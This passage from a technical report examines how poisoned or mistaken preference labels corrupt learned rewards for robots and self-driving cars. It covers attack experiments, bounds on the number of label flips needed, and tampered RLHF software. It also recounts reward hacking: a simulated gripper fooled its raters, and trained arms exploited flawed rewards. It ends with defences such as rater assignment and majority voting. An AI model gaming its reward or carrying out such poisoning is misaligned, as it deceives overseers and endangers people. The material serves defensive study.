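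Keeping information from the attacker offered little protection. In both MuJoCo and Atari, the attack's success fell fairly slowly as the attacker could see and change less of the dataset. Hiding the architecture made almost no difference in MuJoCo.

The attacks were also hard to notice. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons dropped only slightly, especially when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels or fewer. Wu and colleagues argue that with human data, even a drop of more than ten points need not arouse suspicion, because people disagree so much anyway. (The standard defences they tried gave inconsistent protection.)

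### What the control experiments measured

Wu and colleagues measured how the poisoned reward model ranked trajectories but did not train a robot on the poisoned reward, so their experiments don't show whether Hopper would have fallen over. A wrong ranking is a necessary step towards bad behaviour, but a policy trained on the poisoned reward might never come near the promoted trajectory, or might learn worse behaviour.

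The data also differ from a real project's, and the differences could make a real reward either harder or easier to corrupt. Random actions produce flailing, so even the best trajectories were far from competent, and a trained policy would soon move in ways that the dataset didn't cover. The researchers also poisoned a fixed dataset, whereas the usual loop has later rounds of labelling, which give honest raters a chance to mark down the bad behaviour and a dishonest rater more chances to defend it. On the other hand, simulator-derived labels contain no disagreement. Human raters often split 60 to 40, and the crosswalk formula suggests that those comparisons are the easiest to reverse.

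Only the language-model experiment tested a resulting policy. Wu and colleagues trained a chatbot on the poisoned reward and checked whether it gave a randomly chosen target response. It did so less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

The language reward model was also much easier to corrupt than the control models, and corrupting 0.3% of its labels was enough for complete success. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which repeats a limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons involve the same target. Varied road recordings seldom repeat so exactly, but a robot dataset built from a few scripted scenes might. The language result is therefore more relevant to developers using such a dataset than to those with varied data.

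### Limits that hold for any choice of flips

Experiments show what particular attacks achieved, and a cleverer attacker might do better. A mathematical limit would cover every possible choice of labels.

Such limits are possible because flipping a label always changes the push on the reward gap by 1, whatever probability the reward model gives the chosen clip. In the stopped-truck comparison, the correct label widened the gap with a push of 0.18, and the reversed label narrowed it with a push of 0.82, for a total change of 1. If the model had instead given the chosen clip a probability of 0.6, the pushes would have been 0.4 and 0.6, which also add up to 1.

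Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, built a theory of label flips on this property. They studied direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, for policies that score each option by a weighted sum of its features. An attacker who wants to install a particular target policy must cancel out the honest labels' resistance to it. The number of flips $K$ must satisfy

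$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

Here $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$ measures how strongly the uncorrupted data push training away from the target policy, and $\varepsilon$ is how much of that push the attacker can leave uncancelled. The setting $\beta$ scales the effect of every label, and flipping one label can contribute at most $2\beta$.

The direction of the flips matters as well as their number. Yang and colleagues prove that no choice of $K$ flips can succeed if

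$$(\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\left(K + \mu K(K-1)\right)$$

where $B$ is the largest effect of any single flip, and $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the effects of the two most similar flips line up. With $B = 1$ and 100 flips, the attacker can overcome a resistance of at most 10 if all the flips act in unrelated directions ($\mu = 0$). If they can all act in the same direction ($\mu = 1$), the limit rises to 100. The crosswalk is an extreme case of this, since every targeted flip there pushes on the same gap.

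Yang and colleagues note that a flip also has a fixed effect when engineers fit a linear reward model, which scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to obstacles. Similar limits therefore apply to the reward, but not to how a policy trained on that reward behaves over many time steps. They also don't apply to most current robot reward models, which are neural networks, because the effect of a flip on a network depends on the state of its training.

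The limits may well be too optimistic for neural networks. On a dataset of Amazon product ratings, Wu and colleagues had to flip 10% of the labels for their attack to succeed completely against a linear reward model, but only 5% against a neural network. The linear model was almost as accurate, predicting 91.5% of test comparisons correctly, compared with 92.3% for the network. These results come from one dataset outside robotics, but they suggest that a simple reward model is worth trying where it predicts about as well as a network.

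The theory has had only modest tests. Yang and colleagues used artificial data and a collection of text preferences, and they chose targets they knew could be reached by flipping some of the comparisons, such as seven out of 50. Their algorithms recovered those flips, and retraining moved the policy close to the target. Finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally hard in general, which may protect large datasets somewhat, but an attacker does not need the smallest set.

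In a follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) bounded how far any $K$ flips could move a policy when training discards the comparisons with the most potential influence. They can calculate that influence before training, without knowing which labels are false. The proof again covers simple policies, and the tests used language data. They also note that earlier work on robust preference learning mostly dealt with random noise or shifting data. An assessor should therefore not treat a supplier's claim that a method tolerates 20% label noise as assurance against someone deliberately choosing which 0.4% of labels to flip.

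### When the attacker adds comparisons

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how many false comparisons an attacker must add to an honest dataset to make the learner adopt a target policy. Some of its results cover tasks with many steps and a separately learned reward, which makes them closer to robotics than Yang and colleagues' main theory, but they still require the reward to be linear.

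For a learner that is penalised for straying from a starting policy, one result says that the smallest sufficient number of added pairs, $n$, is at most

$$n \le \left\lceil \frac{1}{\xi}\left(\lambda \lVert \omega^\dagger \rVert^2 + \lVert \omega^\dagger \rVert \frac{2\bar n}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) \right\rceil$$

The honest dataset contains $\bar n$ pairs. The vector $\omega^\dagger$ holds reward weights that would produce the target policy, and $\lVert \omega^\dagger \rVert$ is its length. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and $\xi$ is about 0.28.

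The formula is nearly useless for estimating how many pairs a real attack would need. With 10,000 honest pairs, weights of length 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it gives about seven million added pairs. This is an upper bound, so that many pairs are sure to be enough, but the attacker may need far fewer. Yang and colleagues say the result shows that an attacker *needs* a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset, which is a stronger claim than an upper bound can support. In the crosswalk example, doubling the honest labels does double the number of false ones required for a tie. But if the dataset doubles without adding any crosswalks, that number stays the same.

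Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the environment fully and can create a pair of trajectories with any difference in features. A rater has neither advantage, although a company that supplies simulated trajectories might come close. They run no experiments and leave label flips to future work. They also find that when the attacker's target is far away, direct preference optimisation tends to stay closer to its starting policy under attack than reward learning does. This result covers only one-step choices, so it is not a good reason to prefer direct preference optimisation for a robot.

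### Poisoned demonstrations on real robots

Researchers have poisoned the demonstration data used to train physical robots, showing that small amounts of false data can affect them. The percentages of corrupted data in these experiments don't transfer to preference labels, because an attacker who can rewrite the actions in a recording has much more control than one who can only flip labels.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a small desktop arm to put a Lego brick on a black square. They added three false recordings to 320 genuine ones, each pairing a nonsense word in the instruction with a fixed pose. The arm then failed all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the word. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, the same as before the attack. With only one false recording, the arm succeeded in 6.7% of trials with the word. The unpoisoned policy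 succeeded in only 28% of such trials, so the word reduced success even without any false recordings.

Three recordings were probably enough because the nonsense word never occurs in honest data, so nothing contradicts the false examples. At the crosswalk, the attacker's labels have to outnumber 900 honest ones. Preference data would have the same weakness in any situation so rare that it has almost no honest labels.

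In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones to make a robot arm carry out a different task from the one it was given. When a blue cup appeared in the scene, the arm placed it on a plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed task in 72.

Their attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data, so the result applies more to a compromised developer than to a dishonest data supplier. In simulation, with 1% of demonstrations poisoned, their method completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time on average. The strongest earlier attack, which used fixed triggers and ordinary training on mixed data, succeeded 15.5% of the time.

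Bad data can affect simple controllers too. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues corrupted the driving records used to tune an adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. When another car sped up and slowed down in a particular pattern, the poisoned controller crashed every time, while one tuned on clean records never did. An automated tool that searches for failures found one crash in 30 trials.

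### Who could reach enough labels

The 0.4% estimate is for an attacker who can change any label in the dataset. A dishonest rater can falsify only the comparisons they are shown, which changes the estimate a great deal.

Wu and colleagues describe a language dataset with about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, where four dishonest people could poison nearly 6% of the data. That is about 14 times the share needed to reverse the crosswalk result. But if the crosswalk comparisons were distributed evenly among 70 raters, those four would see only 6% of them. Even if all four always chose driving on, the gap would fall only to 1.72. Reversing it would take 32 colluding raters.

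The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of access. It assumes that each rater labels an equal share of the crosswalk comparisons, that dishonest raters always choose driving on, and that the crosswalk reward is again fitted separately.

| Attacker | Share of crosswalk labels within reach | Recorded share for yielding | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 4 of 70 raters | 6% | 85% | 1.72 |
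| 1 of 5 raters | 20% | 72% | 0.94 |
| 3 of 5 raters | 60% | 36% | −0.58 |
| Tampered software that flips 401 labels | 100% | 49.9% | just below 0 |

How a company assigns work therefore matters as much as how many raters it employs. Having 70 raters gives little protection if the same five people rate all the pedestrian scenes, or if raters can pick their own tasks.

An attacker can easily join an anonymous crowdsourcing platform, though Wu and colleagues note that the attack's scale is limited by money and the number of accounts the attacker can create. Vehicle developers often have more control over who labels their data. Aurora uses expert reviewers, and Waymo used trained raters for its published dataset. An outsider would struggle to join such a team, and managers could trace each label to the person who entered it if they kept records.

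In a small team, however, each rater has more influence. One dishonest rater out of five can remove more than half of the crosswalk gap. In-house rating makes an attack less likely, but it makes each rater an attacker recruits more useful to them, and it doesn't protect against mistakes the whole team shares.

An attacker who compromises the training software doesn't need to recruit raters. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, built a training tool that recognises comparisons about hate speech and secretly reverses their labels. One of their reward models predicted 66.7% of comparisons correctly after clean training and 63.4% after the tool had reversed all the comparisons it had identified. A developer could easily dismiss a drop of three points. The drop would be even smaller in the crosswalk example, where a reward model that switched to the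 wrong answer would lose only 0.8 points of accuracy on honest labels across the whole dataset.

Entezami and Naseh tested language models, but robot developers also rely on shared software and data. Burbano and colleagues write that an attacker could get into a vehicle company's records by tampering with the data loggers in its test fleet or by corrupting an outside supplier. Bühler and Schutera cite a community collection of open-source robotics data with 481 datasets and about 22,900 recordings. An attacker would need to upload roughly 230 false recordings to make up 1% of the collection, and could make them from existing footage without owning a robot. Nobody knows whether corrupting 1% of the data would still work at that scale.

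Uploaded recordings can corrupt a reward as well as a policy. Lee and colleagues gave the maximum score to every public demonstration they used, so someone could upload a careless handover and get it that score without being a rater.

Wu and colleagues call the practical exploitation of poisoning an open research question. For a company with vetted raters and restricted access, a tampered tool or a bad supplier seems more plausible than a conspiracy of raters. An honest misunderstanding may be more plausible than either, because it requires no access. If an ambiguous instruction leads 45% of the raters to assume that the pedestrian is waiting for the car to pass, and so to choose driving on, the recorded share of choices for yielding falls to 49.5% and the learned reward is higher for driving on.

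## Recognising how a wrong reward leads to unsafe behaviour

A wrong reward does harm only when it changes what the machine does, and that can happen even when the reward model still ranks the safe option first. In the crosswalk example, a reward model trained on uncorrupted labels scores yielding 2.20 higher than driving on. If driving on also earns a fixed progress bonus of 1.0, the car yields only while that gap is larger than 1.0, so corrupted labels can make the car drive on by shrinking the gap, without reversing the ranking.

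### The action changes before the ranking does

If a share $p$ of the honest labels favours yielding and the progress bonus is $b$, an attacker changes the car's action by flipping a share $f$ of that situation's labels, where

$$f > p - \frac{e^b}{1 + e^b}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of labels for yielding that produces a learned gap of exactly $b$. With $p = 0.9$ and $b = 1.0$ it is 0.731, so the attacker needs to flip about 17% of the crosswalk labels. After 168 of the 1,000 labels are flipped, the gap is 1.005 and the car still yields. The 169th flip lowers the gap to 0.9997 and the car drives on, although reversing the learned preference would take 401 flips.

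After those 169 flips, 731 labels still favour yielding, so an auditor who counted them would find a comfortable majority for the safe option. Testing the reward model on the two clips would not reveal the attack either, because the model still scores yielding higher and matches honest raters 90% of the time, the same rate as before. The fault appears only when someone adds the bonus and checks what the car does.

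The size of the bonus therefore affects safety, though it may seem to concern only passenger convenience. With a bonus of 0.5, the attacker must flip 28% of the crosswalk labels; with 1.5, about 8%; and with 2.0, about 2%. Above 2.20, the car drives on even without false labels. Ordinary labelling mistakes also reduce the gap. If one label in ten flips at random, the gap falls to 1.52, and another 89 targeted flips are enough to change the action.

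Rescaling the learned reward can also move the threshold. Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards to a constant spread before training on them, which is harmless when the learned reward is the only one. But if engineers rescale first and then add the bonus, the relative weight of the two changes. If rescaling halved every learned reward, 20 flips at the crosswalk would be enough.

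(Real crosswalks differ, so a real car would not change its behaviour everywhere at once. It would first stop yielding where the learned gap was already smallest, perhaps where the pedestrian is still a step from the kerb.)

### Why training finds errors that ranking misses

The crosswalk car chooses between two ready-made options. A policy in training has no such list, and developers often limit how far training can move it from its starting behaviour. For that kind of training, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard result, in which the best policy multiplies each trajectory's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

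$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the probability that the starting policy produces trajectory $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that policy. With a smaller $\beta$, the reward is optimised more strongly.

Suppose 278 flips have cut the crosswalk gap to 0.5, so that driving on has the higher total by 0.5, and the starting policy drives on at 5% of crosswalks. The trained policy drives on at 8% of them with $\beta = 1$ and at 89% with $\beta = 0.1$. The same false labels can therefore change the car's behaviour slightly or make it dangerous, depending on $\beta$, a training setting that raters don't see.

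An on-board planner that had both options would drive on every time, so ranking is no safer when the bad option is already on the list. Training is more dangerous when nobody has listed the bad option. If the reward model badly overrates a motion that turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a planner choosing among 12 candidates has about a 0.1% chance of encountering it in any one decision. Each training run in *CriticHack* took 5,040 attempts, so it would have about a 40% chance of encountering the motion at least once, and the training algorithm would then make the motion more likely. The planner will also encounter it eventually, since it makes many decisions a minute, but its generator doesn't learn to propose the motion more often.

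In their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues likewise argue that a reward model must be more faithful the harder a policy optimises against it, whereas a model used to choose among finished attempts only has to rank them correctly.

### A gripper that fooled its raters

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from a project on learning from comparisons. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen and fooled the people judging it.

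These raters were honest, but their labels still count as corrupted preference data. Further rounds of labelling normally catch a policy's bad behaviour, but they would not have helped much here because the next rater would have looked through the same camera. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. The post illustrates the mechanism but gives no figures for how often the trick occurred.

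### Correct labels and a wrong reward

A learned reward can also be wrong even when every preference label is correct. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using the known true reward to label the comparisons. They compared every pair among 324 trajectories, which gave 52,326 labels, and fitted a small neural network to those labels. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one, and repeated each run three times.

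| Task for a simulated arm | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front, so the spoon got closer to the mouth as it moved further back. The reward model learned to reward moving further back. The policy trained on it pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and earned a learned reward of 277, compared with 124 for a policy that fed the person properly. On the reaching task, the arm folded itself up and spun.

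The bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned reward, so the reinforcement learning had worked in that narrow sense. But the bad policies had moved into states that the training comparisons didn't cover. The test comparisons came from the same kind of attempts and missed those states too, so accuracy could stay above 90% while the behaviour was useless.

More labels raised success on the feeding task from 5.7% with 780 labels to 60.3% with the full set, but barely helped on the scratching task. On a simple running task, the problem largely disappeared with 7,140 labels, apparently because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed.

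Tien and colleagues then simulated imperfect raters, including one who reversed 10% of the labels at random. Policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high, and one reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. In one comparison, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and adding more data at the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse. The crosswalk arithmetic, in which random errors mostly shrink the gap, is therefore only limited reassurance, because it covers two options with plenty of labels each and not a neural network's predictions about states that nobody labelled.

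Missing information did the most damage. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the trained arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a version that could observe everything. A policy that also could not observe the food still reached 99.0% when it trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the learned reward. A robot would have the same problem if its raters judged spills by eye but its reward model received only joint positions.

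To stop the policy from exploiting a wrong reward, Tien and colleagues tried one penalty for leaving the states in the data. Performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. They also used a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels as the policy improved. The success rates Tien and colleagues report are therefore probably lower than a project that keeps collecting labels would see.

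### Reward models that miss spills and collisions

General reward models, which score videos of many different tasks, could in principle do better because they learn from far more data. Most of that data shows robots succeeding. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes the models score bad behaviour too highly.

Three models were tested on RoboArena's real-robot videos, with human evaluators' scores as the standard. The test measured how often each model ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluators did. It used every pair with different human scores, so guessing would be right half the time. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, 60% to about 65% for pouring and reorienting objects, and 52% to 62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

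The evidence about safety comes from individual videos. In one, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and set it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. In another, a robot spilled some nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and two of the models raised their scores during the spill. Tian and colleagues did not count how many of the ranking errors involved danger, or train a policy on these rewards. Their results show that the models rank difficult work badly. It is plausible that the models also systematically over-reward unsafe behaviour, but fewer cases support this.

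Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of recorded failures, and they partly tested this explanation on one of the models. Describing typical failures to it in words made little difference. Adding video of real failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding examples of how to lower the score moment by moment during those failures improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. More failure video would not supply the forces and sounds that cameras miss, but Tian and colleagues argue that people could judge the behaviour well without them.

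For their test of 27 reward models, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of learned policies running on five types of real robot across 52 tasks. Annotators marked each moment when the robot gained or lost progress, and separately marked whether each camera view showed enough to judge. Four groups of videos isolate particular mistakes:

- The robot moves as if doing the task but has no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
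- It handles the wrong object or puts the right one in the wrong place.
- It achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera misses the decisive view.

In one video, a robot putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted the scores that nine reward models gave this attempt. Scores from five of the models dropped when the shelf fell, but scores from two ended higher than they were before it fell.

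No model on the benchmark detected setbacks reliably. Robometer caught 26% of them, and 82% of its alarms were false. RoboReward's smaller model caught 4%, partly because its five-point scale is too coarse to register most changes. RynnValue's smaller model caught 51%, but 85% of its alarms were false. GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames at a time, had the best overall score of the general-purpose AI models. It caught 36% of setbacks and raised false alarms about two-thirds of the time. About nine in ten changes in the videos were gains, so a program that always predicts a gain beat half of the specialised single-camera models on a measure that weights gains and setbacks equally.

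The same models were much better at grading finished attempts. Among the tenth of attempts that RoboReward ranked highest, the share of complete successes was about twice what random selection would give, even though RoboReward was nearly blind to setbacks along the way. A developer could reasonably use such a model to pick good recordings. Using its running score to train a policy is much riskier, because the policy would learn from every moment that the model misjudges. (Liang and colleagues scored recorded videos and did not train policies, so this last step is an inference.)

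### When success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* links a reward model's errors to the behaviour of a robot trained on its scores. In five separate runs, Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores to fine-tune the policy of a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer. The success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer further open also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%.

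Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, so the learned reward was responsible for the extra wrong-drawer failures. RoboReward's larger model produced the same pattern as Robometer. A team that tracked only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Training on the Robometer reward raised success from the starting policy's 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Policies trained on true completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials, 14.2 points less often than the Robometer policies. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that the Robometer reward led to more wrong-drawer failures than true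 completion did, though how many more is uncertain.

Nobody had altered any labels, but Robometer could detect that the arm was opening a drawer without detecting whether it was the one named in the instruction. It still looked accurate overall because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Most failures were clumsy attempts that achieved little, so they were easy to score low. When successes were compared only with attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%.

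One might expect training to favour successes anyway, since they scored slightly higher on average. The formula for the trained policy explains why it didn't need to choose. When optimisation is weak, the frequency $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \ln p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

The first term on the right is the outcome's average reward, and the second is the average reward over everything the starting policy does. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were therefore both about 0.3 above the overall average, and both became more common as clumsy attempts became rarer.

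A dangerous behaviour can spread during training as long as it outscores what the policy usually does, even if it scores lower than the safe behaviour. For example, a car that starts training by hesitating at most crosswalks could simultaneously learn to yield smoothly and to drive past pedestrians more often, if the reward model rates both above hesitating.

The average reward that a failure must beat to become more common depends on which behaviours the policy can swap for one another. In a second task, the arm stacked one of two cubes and chose between them by position, so each wrong-cube stack replaced a correct one. Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three layouts would go wrong. In that layout, wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they fell to zero. The rule matched the outcome in all nine sets of runs across both tasks, including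 seven that they had predicted in advance. Optimising more gently slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures but did not prevent it.

They also found a way to fix the reward when training in simulation. After each attempt, software moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original place, renders the pictures again and uses Robometer to rescore the attempt. The arm then gets no reward for moving the wrong drawer. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as when the arm was rewarded for true completion.

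The work covers two simulated tasks and one physical one, and opening the wrong drawer is harmless in itself. Lee and colleagues also found evidence that accuracy helps. They ran reinforcement learning on three simulated arm tasks, using reward models from several stages of training, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the resulting policy. This is compatible with the drawer experiment, where success also rose. A developer who measures only success can't tell whether a harmful side effect is also growing.

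### Two road recalls

Tesla's recalled driving software rolled through stop signs because the company designed it to, although the behaviour can look like a bad habit learned from human drivers. Tesla explains this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. The software let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if seven conditions held. For example, the owner had to have the function switched on, the car had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars, and every road at the junction had to have a limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

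Tesla released the function in October 2020. In January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, the company decided to disable it on 53,822 cars through a software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. The form does not mention training data, so the case is evidence of a questionable design decision, not of corrupted labels.

A policy trained on recordings of people who roll through stop signs could learn to do the same, and an observer at the junction could not tell whether the behaviour was learned or came from a named function like Tesla's. Tesla could switch its function off, but a developer whose policy had learned the habit would have to find the responsible data, retrain the policy and check that the habit had gone.

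In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with its driving software. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour included going straight on from a turn-only lane and not stopping completely. A hand-written rule, a perception error or a bad label could produce any of these behaviours, so the cause cannot be identified from the list alone.

The second case concerns Waymo's driverless taxis passing stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a bus that is letting children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2025, after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). By early December, Texas officials had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The Austin school district said the passes had continued after Waymo updated its software, with five in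 November and another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

Waymo filed a recall on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The same passage mentions features Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles.

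The behaviour resembles the crosswalk example, in which the reward for going outweighs the reward for waiting. That resemblance is not evidence of a shared cause, and the description of the defect does not attribute it to preference data. If the school district's account is right, the episode shows that a developer can know about an unsafe behaviour and update the software without eliminating it.

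### What the public record can reveal about poisoning

None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of preference data in a deployed robot or vehicle. That is weak reassurance, because such a case would be hard to find in the usual public records. The recall form that Tesla completed has entries for the defect, its cause, the parts involved and the remedy, but none for training data or the people who labelled it. Developers also disclose little about their labels and might not recognise a poisoned label themselves.

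Even a complete absence of public cases would be only weak evidence that no attack has happened. Suppose an assessor initially puts a 10% probability on someone having poisoned the preference data of some deployed machine, and thinks such an attack would have a 5% chance of becoming public. Hearing of no case should lower that probability only to about 9.5%. If disclosure exposed half of such attacks, the probability would fall to about 5%.

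Unsafe behaviour is weak evidence of poisoning, because robot arms in the laboratory have learned to spin, miss mouths and open the wrong drawer without any attacker. To confirm poisoning, investigators would need the labels for the relevant scenes and a record of who entered them. They could then retrain the system without the suspect labels and see whether the behaviour goes away.

| Case | Cause | Kind of corruption | Strength of evidence |
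|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper that only appeared to grasp (OpenAI) | Raters could not judge depth on screen | Shared error by honest raters | Limited: one described example without figures, though better depth cues solved it |
| Feeding, reaching and scratching (Tien and colleagues) | The reward model learned coincidences in the data | None in the main test; simulated rater errors made matters worse | Strong for these simulated tasks, where the true reward was known |
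| Lid hitting a bowl, spilled nuts (Tian and colleagues) | Too few recorded failures, in the researchers' view | Gaps in the data, not false labels | Good for poor ranking on real robots; thinner for unsafe behaviour in particular |
| Setbacks in RRM-Bench-1K (Liang and colleagues) | Scores follow the appearance of progress | None identified | Strong for scoring errors; no trained policies |
| Wrong drawer (Luo and colleagues) | The reward model did not distinguish the named drawer from another | None | Strong in simulation, with repeated runs and a true-reward control; moderate on hardware |
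| Tesla rolling stops, 2022 | A function that Tesla designed | None | Strong: the manufacturer's own filing |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Software let cars set off too early; no established link to labels | None shown | Strong for the behaviour; none for corrupted labels |

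## Collecting, screening and training on judgements that may be corrupted

Investigators can trace unsafe behaviour to false labels only if developers recorded from the start who gave each answer and what that person saw. Careful collection also makes labels harder to corrupt, which matters because later remedies are weaker.

### Choosing raters and assigning their work

An attacker with ten accounts can get around any per-account limit, so a developer should tie each account to one verified person. But checking identities costs money and shrinks the pool of annotators, which gives each one more influence. Wu and colleagues recommend a large number of annotators who each label a small part of the dataset. A developer willing to vet a large pool can follow this advice and still verify everyone. Otherwise, it could reserve comparisons that involve possible injury for vetted annotators and send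 questions about comfort to everyone else.

Raters shouldn't choose their own comparisons. In the crosswalk example, 1,000 of the 100,000 labels compare yielding with driving on. If 70 raters share the work equally, each supplies about 1,430 labels, so a rater who could pick tasks could answer every crosswalk comparison and still do less than an equal share.

A cap on each person's share of the comparisons would prevent this if it applied to each situation separately rather than to the dataset as a whole. If nobody may answer more than 2% of the crosswalk comparisons, four dishonest raters can answer at most 80 of them. Those 80 answers would lower the learned reward gap from 2.20 to about 1.57, and a car with a progress bonus of 1.0 would still yield.

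The drawback is that someone has to sort the clips into situations before labelling starts, and an attacker may pick a situation that nobody listed. Random assignment also stops a developer from sending particular truck scenes to particular truck drivers, although software can still assign work at random within a group of specialists.

### Taking a majority vote

Wu and colleagues also suggest asking many people each question and recording the majority's answer. Suppose 6% of raters are malicious and always answer wrongly, while the others make honest mistakes 10% of the time. The probability that a single label is wrong is

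$$0.06 \times 1 + 0.94 \times 0.10 = 0.154$$

If five randomly chosen raters answer each question, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.154)^k(0.846)^{5-k} \approx 0.029$$

The error rate falls from 15.4% to about 2.9%. (A vote of three would bring it down to 6.4%.) But the result for any one question depends heavily on who is on the panel:

| Malicious raters on a panel of five | Chance that the majority is wrong |
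|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

With four malicious raters among 70, a randomly chosen five-person panel includes three or more of them only about 0.07% of the time. But if raters can choose their items, three of the four can join the same panels and outvote the other two members. They could reverse the crosswalk preference by controlling about half of its 1,000 panels. Each would need to give only about 500 answers, or 7% of what each rater would give if the work were divided equally. The developer would have paid for five times as many answers without protecting the crosswalk preference.

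The calculation also assumes that honest mistakes are independent. Suppose honest raters are always right on 80% of the clips but can only guess on the other 20%, because a parked van hides the pedestrian. Their average error is still 10%, but voting doesn't reduce it, because the majority of five guesses is no more accurate than one guess. A better camera view would help more than extra raters.

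Majority voting slightly amplifies a misunderstanding that most raters share. If an ambiguous instruction leads 55% of raters to prefer driving on, the majority of a five-rater panel will prefer it 59% of the time.

A vote also exaggerates ordinary differences of opinion. If 60% of people prefer one path to another, a majority of a five-person panel will choose it 68% of the time, and the gap between the paths' learned rewards nearly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.77. Voting therefore suits questions with a right answer, such as which clip ends in a collision. For matters of taste, training on all five answers preserves the actual split in opinion. A developer who stores every individual answer can use either method.

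Asking five people to judge every comparison is expensive, and the same money could pay for single answers to five times as many comparisons. Collecting repeat answers only for the dangerous comparisons is much cheaper. In the crosswalk example, it would add 4,000 answers to the original 100,000.

### Test questions, repeats and reasons

Test questions are comparisons whose right answer the engineers already know. They catch raters who aren't paying attention or have misread the instructions, but they are less useful against someone who lies selectively. If 5% of a rater's 1,430 questions are tests, spread evenly across situations, there is a 49% chance that none involves a crosswalk, in which case an attacker who lies only about crosswalks would pass every test.

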